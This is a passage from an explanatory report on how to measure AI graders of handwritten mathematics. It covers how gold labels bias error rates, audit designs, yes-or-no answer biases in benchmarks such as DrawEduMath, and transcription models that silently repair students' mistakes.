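An adjudicator has little to decide when the work is simple arithmetic. Henkel and colleagues report nearly 100% agreement between human graders on the 288 Ghanaian answers described earlier. The graders disagreed on only a few points, such as whether to accept a simplified form of the answer or count work that the student had scratched out, and they settled all of these by discussion.

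Their second experiment used 150 drawings by American elementary-school pupils, including number lines, shapes and graphs, from a collection related to the one Lucy and colleagues used. Two expert mathematics teachers independently judged each drawing correct or incorrect, and agreed on about 76%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.45. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

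where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ works out at about 56%, so the teachers achieved a little under half of the possible improvement on chance.

A third rater reviewed the disagreements and resolved nearly all of them, but Henkel and colleagues estimate that expert teachers could still reasonably disagree about 10 to 20 of the drawings. If such a drawing has a definite label, a grader that gives the other defensible verdict is marked wrong. Disagreeing with the label on half of these drawings would alone add 3 to 7 percentage points to a grader's overall error rate.

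The four models were right on 61% to 64% of the drawings when they saw only the image, and on 72% to 75% when they also had a person's written description. With descriptions, their kappa against the final labels was 0.43 to 0.47. Henkel and colleagues note that this is similar to the agreement between the two teachers and may be close to the best possible result.

However, the models' verdicts are compared with an adjudicated label, while the teachers' verdicts are compared with each other, so the results are not directly comparable. When the teachers disagreed, the label had to match one of them, so on average each teacher matched it on about 88% of the drawings (the 76% on which they agreed, plus half of the rest). This overstates the teachers' accuracy, because their own verdicts helped determine the label. But if two equally accurate teachers make mistakes independently, 76% agreement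 still implies that each is right about 86% of the time. The models were well below that, even with the descriptions.

### Right answer, wrong working

Some drawings were hard to judge because the pupil had written a correct formula next to an incorrect picture, or the reverse. One arithmetic answer is hard to judge for the same reason. In the question, a workman cuts off one fifth of a pipe, the piece is 3 metres long, and the student has to find the original length, which is 3 × 5 = 15 metres. The student multiplied 3 by one fifth to get 3/5, incorrectly wrote that this equals 15/5, and then gave 15 as the final answer.

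GPT-4.1 read the 15 correctly but marked the answer as wrong. Henkel and colleagues say a human teacher would be unlikely to make this error. They suggest that the model penalised the working, but this is an inference, because the model gave no reason for its verdict.

Whether the verdict was a mistake depends on what the grader was supposed to judge. The prompt asked for a description of the rough work, then the exact final answer, then whether "the student's answer" was correct. The worksheet had a box labelled "Final Answer", so the prompt most naturally means that only the number counted, in which case GPT-4.1 over-reported. But a teacher who wanted to know whether the student could find a whole from a fraction of it would want this answer flagged. Under a rubric that judged the method, passing the answer would mean overlooking an error.

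*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) lists recurring disagreements between an AI grader and official examiners. The AI sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking final answer when the reasoning behind it had serious errors. It also applied the rules on carried-forward errors differently from the examiners. Suppose a student miscalculates a speed in part (a) and uses it correctly in part (b). The number in part (b) is wrong, but many marking schemes deduct only for the first mistake. Flagging part (b) is over-reporting under those schemes, but correct under a scheme that requires every result to be right.

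A grader could therefore defend calling the pipe answer either correct or incorrect unless the rubric specifies what is being judged. A tester can avoid this problem by giving the final answer and the working separate gold labels. The pipe answer would then have a correct final answer and faulty working, and the tester could calculate both error rates separately for final answers and for working.

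### How the choice of label biases the rates

Having a second person grade the same work helps more with carelessness than with differences of judgement. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, two researchers, an experienced instructor and a first-time teacher, answered the same yes-or-no rubric questions about engineering students' work and agreed 83% of the time. They attributed 73% of their disagreements to interpretation, such as how strictly to apply a criterion, and the rest to human error. They then discussed the disagreements and used the agreed answers as the gold label. The instructor's initial answers matched the gold label 93.8% of the time, the first-time teacher's 86.8%, and the AI grader's 92.5%. This comparison favours the two researchers, because they wrote the gold label themselves.

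The researchers then rechecked the AI's apparent mistakes. In 7.5% of them, about 4 out of 53, the AI was right and the agreed label was wrong. Because this kind of check covers only apparent mistakes, it can raise the AI's score but not lower it, and it can't find errors that the AI and both researchers missed.

Medical testers call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, gives special attention to the practice's problems in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on testing without a perfect standard. They report that discrepant resolution is generally not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

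The bias can be large. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive models judged 1,000 AI-written proofs, and a proof passed only if all three accepted it. They failed 76 of the 341 proofs that human experts had passed, an apparent over-reporting rate of 22%, and passed 45 of the 659 that the experts had failed, an apparent miss rate of 7%. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then re-marked 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier verdict. Its verdict matched the experts' on 22 and the three models' on 18.

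If GPT-5.5's verdicts were correct for all 121 disputed proofs, the over-reporting rate would fall to about 11% and the miss rate to about 4%. Grayzel does not make this correction, which would be unsafe because nobody re-marked the 879 proofs on which the models and the experts agreed, and some of those shared verdicts may be wrong. GPT-5.5 might also make the same mistakes as the other models. Many of the disputes depended on a matter of judgement, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Others came from the marking scale. Of the 45 proofs that only the models passed, 32 had an expert mark of 4 or 5 out of 7, which the models' instructions did not allow.

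Researchers can investigate disagreements without using the results to revise their rates. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, reports follow-up tests on disputed samples but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. When there is no reliable standard, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement", which do not imply that either side is right.

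For programming exercises, gold labels can come from running the student's code on a set of inputs and checking the outputs, rather than from a teacher's opinion of each answer. A program may pass every test and still contain a bug that none of them triggers, so a grader that finds the bug appears to over-report. A correct program may also fail a test over a detail such as an extra space in the output, and a grader that passes the program then appears to overlook an error.

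A tester can also plant an error in correct work, so that its location is known. But a planted error may be easier to spot than a student's own, particularly if the later lines no longer follow from the altered one. The tester must also check that the grader found the planted error and did not flag something else in the same answer instead.

| Gold label | Likely bias in the over-reporting rate | Likely bias in the miss rate |
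|---|---|---|
| One teacher | Too high if the teacher missed errors that the grader found | Too high if the teacher marked down sound work, too low if both missed the same errors |
| Two teachers, disputed answers left out | Too low, because hard cases disappear | Too low, for the same reason |
| Two teachers, with a third to settle disputes | Too high if both teachers missed an error | Too high if both marked down sound work, too low if all missed the same errors |
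| Blind adjudication, only where grader and teacher disagree | Too low, because shared false flags remain hidden | Too low, because shared misses remain hidden |
| Tests that run code | Too high if the tests miss bugs | Too high if the tests reject sound programs |
| Planted errors | Too high if the original work already contained errors | Too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones |

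### An audit, step by step

Researchers can correct for the bias in discrepant resolution by checking some agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a way to estimate a medical test's accuracy when researchers re-test the disputed samples and a random selection of the undisputed ones. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues caution that it is not yet clear whether such designs remove all the bias. A school can apply the same idea by checking a sample of the work its grader flagged and a sample of the work the grader passed.

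1. Before looking at the grader's output, write down what counts as an error. The rule should cover faulty working behind a right answer, carried-forward errors and abandoned attempts.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged answers and another from the passed answers. Record how many answers each group contains in total.
3. Remove all marks and comments, and shuffle the two samples together so that nobody can tell which group an answer came from.
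4. Ask two teachers to mark every sampled answer independently and note the line where each error occurs.
5. Show them any further errors that the AI or the original teacher reported. Rewrite every report in the same brief form, such as "line 3: wrong sign", and hide its source. Mix in some invented reports to see how readily the teachers accept a false one.
6. Ask a third teacher, who also doesn't know the sources, to settle the remaining disputes. This teacher can label an answer "ambiguous".
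7. Calculate both rates, allowing for the different sizes of the two groups.

The fifth step can uncover errors that both teachers missed, without showing the teachers the model's full argument. It still gives the grader a slight advantage, because the grader's reports influence the gold label. The tester should therefore calculate the rates using the labels from before this step as well as after it.

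For the calculation, let N₁ be the number of answers the grader flagged and N₀ the number it passed. Let a be the share of sampled flagged answers that really contain an error, and b the share of sampled passed answers that do. Then

F = N₁(1 − a) / [N₁(1 − a) + N₀(1 − b)]

M = N₀b / [N₁a + N₀b]

Suppose the grader flagged 310 answers and passed 690, and the tester sampled 100 from each group. The teachers find errors in 61 of the sampled flagged answers and 1 of the sampled passed answers. The over-reporting rate is then 15% and the miss rate 3.5%. Without the adjustment for group size, they would be 28% and 1.6%.

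If the teachers had found errors in two of the passed answers instead of one, the miss rate would have doubled to about 7%, while the over-reporting rate would barely have changed. When a grader passes most of the work, the sample of passed answers therefore needs to be larger than the sample of flagged ones. If some answers are ambiguous, the rates need to be calculated twice, once counting those answers as sound and once as faulty.

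With the same labels and adjustment, the tester can also calculate the original teacher's over-reporting and miss rates. In the astronomy course, these rates would have shown how much of Claude's extra strictness came from errors the graders had missed and how much from errors Claude had reported where there were none.

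## What yes-or-no correctness questions reveal

When a model answers a yes-or-no question about correctness, such as whether a student put the decimal point in the right place, a wrong answer is either over-reporting or overlooking. But the wording of the question also affects which of the two errors the model appears to make.

### A benchmark of real handwritten work

*DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, built from 2,030 images of handwritten and hand-drawn answers. American students in grades 2 through 12 produced the answers while working on 188 math problems on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. Some students drew on a screen and others photographed their paper, so some images are smudged, blurred or poorly lit.

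For each problem, a teacher wrote up to five questions to ask about any student's answer, such as "Did the student correctly apply the scale factor of 1/2?" Teachers then answered these questions, along with two general ones about strategy and errors, for each student in the sample. This produced 11,661 question-answer pairs. Language models generated another 44,362 from the teachers' written descriptions of the images.

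Correctness was the subject of 23% of the questions that teachers wrote for particular problems, but of less than 2% of those that language models generated. A benchmark with only generated questions would have barely tested whether a model can recognise a mistake.

The model being tested receives an image of the problem and the student's answer, along with one question, and replies in words. A second model, the judge, rates how similar the reply is to the reference answer on a scale from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 counts as correct. Baral and colleagues checked their judge against people on 500 replies, and it agreed with them on 89.6%. Most of its errors were too lenient, as it accepted 46 replies that people had rejected and rejected only 6 that people had accepted.

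That judge was an older model, so Lucy and colleagues replaced it with a majority vote of three newer ones. The scores matched human judgements about as closely as before. The eleven models under test were all released in 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they included two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Questions about correctness and errors were the hardest kind for these models, as they had been for the four that Baral and colleagues tested, which averaged 48% on them.

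### Dividing the questions by what the student did

To find out which way the models erred, Lucy and colleagues first divided the questions about correctness by type. Yes-or-no questions about one part of a solution made up 50.4%, and the open-ended question "What errors does the student make in their response?" made up 45.0%. The remaining 4.5% were mostly about details of an error, such as the incorrect product a student calculated. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, identified the yes-or-no questions.

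GPT-5-mini then classified the student as right or wrong in each of the 2,274 binary questions, based on the question and its reference answer. The meaning of "yes" or "no" depends on the question. A teacher's "yes" to "Is there an error in the way that the number line has been drawn?" means the student was wrong, but "yes" to the question about the scale factor means the student was right. GPT-5-mini labelled the student right in 59.01% of the questions, or about 1,342, and wrong in the other 932.

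The last step was to compare each model's scores on the two groups. A low score suggests over-reporting where the student was right and overlooking where the student was wrong.

Lucy and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's labels by hand on samples of 200. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. GPT-5-mini scored 0.975 for recognising binary questions and 0.925 for deciding whether the student was right. It scored 0.984 on a related task, deciding whether a teacher's answer to the open-ended question described any error.

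The label that matters most for the direction of a model's mistakes has the lowest of these scores. If GPT-5-mini was equally likely to err either way, an F1 of 0.925 means it mislabelled about 12 to 18 of the 200 examples. A wrong label puts a question in the wrong group, which makes the two group scores more alike, but it does not turn a model's correct reply into an incorrect one. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions about sound work and 50% of those about faulty work. With 12 wrong labels in 200, split evenly, its scores would appear as 88% and 53%. A model's real lean toward one kind of mistake is therefore probably a little stronger than measured.

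Some models scored lower when the student's work was correct, and others when it was wrong. Lucy and colleagues plot the scores of individual models but describe the two tendencies only in general terms. They found no pattern shared by all of one developer's models or by successive versions within a family. A school that has measured how one version errs would need to measure again after an update.

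### What guessing would score

Some models scored close to 50% on the binary questions, which Lucy and colleagues describe as barely better than chance. Tossing a coin would give a score of about 50%, but a model can also guess in other ways. The table gives the expected scores for several kinds of guesser, and for a hypothetical model that can tell some faulty work from sound work.

| How the model answers | Student right (1,342) | Student wrong (932) | All questions | Balanced accuracy |
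|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 100% | 0% | 59% | 50% |
| Always "there is an error" | 0% | 100% | 41% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Correct" at random, 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| Finds half the errors, wrongly flags 10% of sound work | 90% | 50% | 74% | 70% |

A model that always answered "correct" would get 59% of all the questions right without looking at an image. An overall score of 60% would therefore be no evidence of skill, although it is well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

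A grader that guesses can score anything from 0% to 100% on sound or faulty work alone, but its two scores add up to 100%. The meaning of a 50% score on faulty work therefore depends on the score on sound work. If that score is also 50%, the grader shows no ability to find errors, which in signal detection terms is a d′ of zero. If it is 90%, the grader overlooks half the errors but still provides useful information. With 932 questions, sampling error would usually leave a coin-tosser's score between 47% and 53%, or in a slightly wider range because several questions can concern the same image.

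Guessing scores even higher when errors are rare. Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026) ranks models on handwritten university work in linear algebra, differential equations and computer science. Each model receives a list of possible deductions and decides which ones apply. About 87% of the deductions do not apply, so a model that never deducted anything would be right about 87% of the time. An earlier version of the ranking gave credit only for submissions where the model got every deduction right, and a grader that deducted nothing scored 42%. The current version uses balanced accuracy instead.

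By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in November 2026, with 91.3%. All ten top models missed real errors more often than they deducted points for correct work. This result is more uniform than that of Lucy and colleagues, who found that models erred in both directions. However, the two tests differ in mathematical level and task format.

### When "yes" means "correct" and when it means "error"

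Every item on a SAGE rubric describes a fault, so a model that was merely biased against ticking boxes would look lenient even if it had no general bias toward judging students correct. Vals AI has some evidence of a bias against ticking. When it told the models to deduct whenever an item applied and not to give the benefit of the doubt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 11 percentage points more of the errors. Kimi K3 barely changed, which suggests that it had failed to detect the errors it missed.

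Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. If a model tends to answer "yes" when it is unsure, it will pass faulty work when asked "Did the student place the decimal correctly?" and flag sound work when asked "Is there an error in the number line?" It will look lenient on the first question and harsh on the second because "yes" means "correct" in one and "error" in the other.

Sorting the questions by whether the student was right does not solve this. If most questions in a benchmark use the first wording, a habit of saying "yes" will look like a tendency to overlook errors. Lucy and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two wordings, so such habits could explain some of the differences they found between models.

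The remedy is to ask about both sound and faulty work with both wordings. Suppose a tester has 100 sound and 100 faulty pieces of work and puts both questions to two graders, G and H. Their accuracy might look like this:

| Question | State of the work | Right answer | Grader G | Grader H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it correct?" | Sound | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| "Is it correct?" | Faulty | No | 55% | 55% |
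| "Is there an error?" | Sound | No | 60% | 95% |
| "Is there an error?" | Faulty | Yes | 90% | 55% |

With only the first question, G and H are indistinguishable. Both over-report on 5% of sound work and miss 45% of errors. With the second question, H's rates stay the same, but G over-reports on 40% of sound work and misses only 10% of errors. Two subtractions separate the habits:

lean towards "yes" = average accuracy where "yes" is right − average accuracy where "no" is right

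lean towards passing = average accuracy on sound work − average accuracy on faulty work

G leans towards "yes" by 92.5 − 57.5 = 35 points and towards passing work by 77.5 − 72.5 = 5 points. H leans towards "yes" by 0 points and towards passing work by 40. H is lenient and needs a lower threshold for flagging errors. G's problem is mostly a habit of saying "yes", so a teacher could catch many of its mistakes by asking both questions and checking the work wherever the answers contradict each other.

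### Yes-sayers and no-sayers

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used the same crossed design to test 29 language models on everyday logic. For example, if someone might be at a party, it does not follow that the person probably will be. The researchers asked about valid and invalid conclusions in both a positive form, such as "Is it true that…?", and a negative form, such as "Is it false that…?"

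The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family answered "yes" to nearly everything. In the positive form, it accepted 99.7% of the valid conclusions and 97% of the invalid ones. In the negative form, it called 84% of the valid conclusions and 88% of the invalid ones wrong. A grader that behaved this way would pass nearly all work under the first wording and flag nearly all of it under the second. Google's smallest Gemma 4 model tended to answer "no". It accepted only 45% of the valid conclusions in the positive form and called fewer than 2% of the invalid ones wrong in the negative form.

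Hasan and colleagues summarise each model by its "floor", which is its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right or on those where "no" is right, whichever is lower. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Graders G and H above would have floors of 0.575 and 0.75. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was 0.675.

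Even models from the same family leaned in different directions. The Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) leaned towards "yes", while those with 4 and 14 billion leaned towards "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes" and Claude Opus 4.7 towards "no". The experiment switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning wherever possible, so a grader that works through a solution first may behave differently.

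The wording of the reversed question also matters. Across all the models, accuracy was 52.3% when the negative question used a word such as "incorrect", and 33.6% when it used "not correct" for the same conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, in which case "yes" would mean the conclusion is correct. So "Is there an error in this step?" is a safer reversal of "Is this step correct?" than "Is this step not correct?"

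Even with clearly worded questions, a study has to compare the right pairs of answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the tendency of human survey respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes. Five models answered about 38,000 variations of questions on legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

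The counts in the paper support a different reading of the English results, in which four of the five models lean towards "yes". A consistent model that answers "no" to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" should answer "yes" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and vice versa, so exactly half its answers across the two wordings should be "no". The share was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and between 35% and 40% for the other four models. Braun instead compared the "no" answers to the second question with the number of times a model had chosen "void" when offered "valid" or "void", even though a "no" to that question means that the clause is valid.

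All five models rejected a larger share of statements when asked whether they agreed or disagreed than when choosing between two named options. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 37% to an average of 57%. Part of the difference may come from a preference for the first of the two named options, which was always the one proposed in the agree-or-disagree questions. If the pattern holds for student work, asking "Do you agree that this step is valid?" could produce more over-reporting than asking "Is this step valid or invalid?"

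When a model chooses between named options, it may favour one because of its position in the list. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated this effect from bias towards the answer word itself. Huang had ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judge moral dilemmas, and varied the polarity of the question and the order of the answers. Some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

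On a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the answer for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", scoring −0.08, but with neutral labels it scored 0.42 in favour of whichever answer affirmed the question's proposal. A test that only reversed yes-or-no questions would therefore have detected Claude's bias but not GPT-5.6-Luna's. Testers can avoid this by using the same answer format that the grader will use with students.

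Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify the replies. Classifiers from two developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both classified, and the resulting positions were close to those from numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. The same approach would suit grading. The grader would write its judgement of the decimal point in a sentence, and another program would convert it into "correct" or "incorrect".

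Models that take images have often leaned towards "yes". Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, studied LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model from 2023. On three sets of questions where "yes" was right about half the time, it answered "yes" more than 90% of the time. In *VaPR* (2025), LLaVA and Qwen vision-language models favoured "yes" before further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and "no" afterwards. Training can thus reverse a model's tendency from one version to the next, which may be one reason why the versions that Lucy and colleagues tested did not share a pattern.

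Chan and colleagues use a scoring method that would also work for student answers. They pair nearly identical prompts, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no", and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on the separate questions but 0% on the pairs, and random guessing scores 25% on the pairs. DrawEduMath has about a dozen students' answers to each problem, so a tester could pair the work of a student who placed the decimal point correctly with the work of one who did not, and ask the same question about both.

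### Why the open-ended question is a different test

The benchmark's other main question about correctness, "What errors does the student make in their response?", presupposes that the student made at least one error. When the work is sound, the model has to reject that assumption to answer correctly. *FramingQA* (2026) tests how models respond to assumptions embedded in questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, and describes models reasoning from a false assumption even when nobody is pressing them to agree. Lucy and colleagues saw similar mistakes with questions about, for instance, the dots in an array that a student had never drawn.

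The wording of this question may therefore cause some of the over-reporting. A tester could measure this effect by also asking the same model, "Is this response fully correct, or does it contain an error?"

A second difficulty is that the model only has to reply that there are no errors when the student's work is sound, but has to match the teacher's description of the error when the work is faulty. Suppose two graders each score 40% on 100 faulty answers. The first finds no error in the remaining 60, while the second reports an error in all 100 but describes the wrong one in 60. If we count only whether they recognize that an answer is faulty, the first grader has a miss rate of 60% and the second has a miss rate of zero. But in those 60 answers, the second grader has still overlooked the real error and may also have reported one that does not exist.

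The model that judges the replies adds to the uncertainty. If a student made two errors and the reply mentions only one, the judge must decide whether the reply is close enough to the teacher's answer. A lenient judge, like the one in the original DrawEduMath study, may accept a vague description that would not help a student.

A model's scores on the binary and open-ended questions are not directly comparable. Lucy and colleagues found that models seemed to do better on the binary questions, and they note that a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess. A model that always answered "no errors" to the open-ended question would still score 100% on error-free work, but a model is unlikely to describe a particular error correctly by guessing.

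The wording of a yes-or-no question also affects which errors the model looks for. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an AI judge searched pieces of reasoning for errors, some of which were missing premises. It caught between 31% and 90% of the missing premises, depending on the prompt. The rate was near the bottom of that range when the judge was asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Another prompt also included an instruction to check for a missing premise.

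A question about the decimal point gives a similar hint. The DrawEduMath teachers wrote most of their questions to apply to any student's answer to a problem, and the instructions they received suggested asking about common errors. A model might do well on these questions and still miss an unusual mistake when it has to search a whole page without guidance. The miss rate on binary questions could therefore underestimate how often models miss errors in ordinary grading.

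A tester can still get useful error rates from open-ended replies by scoring them in two stages. The first stage records only whether the reply reports any error, and the second checks whether it describes the error correctly. GPT-5-mini already did the first stage for the teachers' replies, with an F1 of 0.984, and a similar prompt could classify the models' replies.

Suppose a grader reports no error in 80 of 100 sound answers. It reports an error in 70 of 100 faulty answers and describes the error correctly in 45 of those 70. Ordinary scoring, which requires a correct description, gives this grader 80% on sound work and 45% on faulty work, so it appears to have a strong tendency to overlook errors. Scoring in two stages, detection first and then description, gives an over-reporting rate of 20% and a miss rate of 30%, so the tendency is much weaker. The rest of the gap comes from the 25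 faulty answers in which the grader reported an error but described it incorrectly.

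## Why graders overlook real errors

An AI grader can miss a student's error at several points. It may describe a correct answer instead of what is on the page, or correct the mistake while transcribing the student's work. Even with an accurate transcription, it may fail to find the faulty step or may defer to what the student claims.

### Describing the expected answer

Most questions in DrawEduMath, the benchmark of schoolchildren's handwritten mathematics, ask about what is on the page, such as how many triangles the student drew. Lucy and colleagues found that all eleven models answered these descriptive questions less accurately when the student's work contained an error.

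Difficult problems might cause this pattern by producing both more student errors and more confusing drawings. To rule that out, Lucy and colleagues compared answers to the same problem, using the regression

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁sᵢⱼ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is a model's average score on descriptive questions about student i's answer to problem j, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if that answer is free of errors and 0 otherwise. The term uⱼ accounts for how easy or hard problem j is for the model, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. The coefficient β₁ is the gap in the model's score between error-free answers and answers with errors to the same problem. It ranged from 0.06 for GPT-5 to 0.10 for Llama 4 Scout, or 6 to 10 percentage points.

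Students who make mistakes might also hand in messier pages, which could explain the gap. To test this, the lead author redrew 336 answers with a digital pen, one faulty and one correct for each of 168 problems, keeping everything in its original position. The models generally scored higher on the clean versions, but the gap remained.

| Model | Gap on original images | Gap on redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
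| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 points | 5.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 points | 7.3 points |

Claude's gap shrank by almost half, so untidiness may explain part of it, although 336 images are too few to be sure. The other three gaps changed little.

Some of the wrong descriptions suggest that graders may also overlook errors because they misread the student's work as correct. In one problem, students drew squares to represent cups of red paint, and the correct number was 9. One student drew 12, but a model reported 9, which left no error to flag.

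Lucy and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing the wrong descriptions of faulty work with the true descriptions of correct students' work on the same problem. Between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the wrong descriptions matched what most of the correct students had done. That could explain the whole gap. If a model misdescribes faulty work 30% of the time, and 30% of those descriptions match a correct answer, the matches account for 9 percentage points.

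Lucy and colleagues do not estimate how many matches would occur by chance. When a question has only two or three plausible answers, a wrong answer will often match the correct students' answer by chance. One possible explanation they offer is that models assume the student's work is correct. They suggest that this assumption comes from training mostly on correct mathematics, but they did not test this.

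A model that can't make out a drawing may also guess the most likely answer. Since correct solutions tend to resemble each other, the guess will often be right for correct work and wrong for faulty work. If this were the whole cause, clearer images should remove the difference in accuracy between the two. The redrawing experiment suggests that they remove only part of it.

A model that misdescribes part of a student's work may still catch the student's mistake, because the mistake may be elsewhere on the page. An assumption that the work is correct also does not seem to be the main influence on verdicts. If it were, every model should lean towards passing work, but some leaned towards marking it wrong on DrawEduMath's questions about correctness.

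### Errors that disappear in transcription

In the grading system at Irvine, a model transcribes the handwriting before a model grades the transcript. If the transcription corrects a student's mistake, the grader cannot find it.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, a calculus quiz asked for the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from the right. The student correctly reduced the expression to x + 2, but then wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the page three times, and the third transcript contained 3 + 2 = 5.

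The transcription prompt included the quiz problem to help the model interpret unclear handwriting. This context can lead the model to write what the student should have written, but it is often useful. In another answer, GPT-4.1-mini added brackets that the student had left out and correctly read a faint minus sign. Mathpix, a conventional transcription program, copied the page more literally and made several errors, and the student lost a point as a result. On 171 difficult solutions, 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcripts were good enough for grading, compared with 55% of Mathpix's.

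When Yu and colleagues added an instruction not to correct mathematical errors, logical errors or typos, the model stopped correcting 3 + 2 = 6, even over repeated runs. It still made unwanted corrections in fewer than 2% of all samples. In one of these samples, a student working on a series wrote 3⁴⁻¹ in a denominator, but the model transcribed it as 3⁴⁺³, which the series required.

The 2% figure may understate the problem, because a model can repair an error only in an answer that contains one. If 30% of the answers were faulty, repairs in 2% of all answers could affect almost 7% of the faulty ones. Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the repairs changed a mark.

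The same thing happens with clearly printed text. Lee, Ak and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 typed pages in English, Chinese and Korean for *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), then had fifteen systems transcribe the pages. Some alterations scrambled the inner letters of words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd".

The two conventional text-recognition programs never restored an original word. When GPT-5.4-mini made a mistake on a scrambled English word, it restored the original word 24% of the time. olmOCR, a model specialised in transcription, did so 59% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. These percentages must be shares of the mistakes, not of all scrambled words as the paper's text treats them, because the categories add up to 100% without including correct transcriptions. GPT-5.4-mini got only 3.4% of scrambled words wrong, so it restored fewer than 1% of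 the total.

Slightly altered words were the most likely to be read as the originals. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a single highlighted word. It gave the original word for 5% of scrambled words and 6% of words with look-alike letters, but for none made up of random letters. Among scrambled words, it did so for 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. This happened mostly when the model's internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. If the same holds for mathematics, a model would be especially likely to overlook a single wrong sign in an otherwise standard line, but this is a guess, because Lee, Ak and colleagues tested only typed prose.

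They also told two small Qwen models to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. Scrambling had raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 2.04 percentage points, but with the instruction it raised the rate by 1.07. Across both models and all three kinds of alteration, the instruction removed roughly 30% to 50% of the added errors. However, it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

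Checking final grades is a poor way to find transcription errors. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models transcribe 513 handwritten solutions from a university circuit analysis course, and compared the results with expert-checked transcripts. Depending on the model, 38% to 85% of the transcripts contained at least one error. GPT-5.1 then graded the transcripts, and only 8% to 20% of the transcription errors led to a wrong grade. The rest affected parts of the solution that the rubric did not cover, or made no difference to the outcome.

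This study is weaker evidence about overlooked errors than those figures might suggest. Sun and colleagues note that transcription errors mainly caused undeserved deductions. Their categories do not separate misreadings that remove a student's mistake from those that introduce one. Dropping a minus sign can do either, depending on whether the sign belonged there. The researchers also tested a second round of grading to catch transcription errors, but it covered only solutions that had lost points in the first round, so a solution whose only mistake had disappeared in transcription would not have been rechecked.

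### When the model has an accurate description

Lucy and colleagues tested whether misreading alone explains the overlooked errors by giving four models the teachers' written descriptions of the student's work along with the images. They left out 262 images whose descriptions contained information about correctness, which could have given away the answers.

The models did better on questions about correctness and errors when they had the descriptions, but still worse than they had on other kinds of questions about the same images without descriptions. They therefore have trouble judging the work as well as seeing it.

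In another version of the experiment, the models wrote their own descriptions before answering, and their scores came close to those with the teachers' descriptions. A model's own description can't add information that the model couldn't get from the image, so much of the improvement seems to come from putting the work into words before judging it, rather than from seeing it more accurately.

The experiment is limited as evidence about missed errors. Its scores cover both correct and faulty work, so some of the improvement may come from less over-reporting. A teacher's description may also omit the detail that matters. In the study by Henkel and colleagues, human descriptions also improved verdicts on children's drawings, but many verdicts were still wrong.

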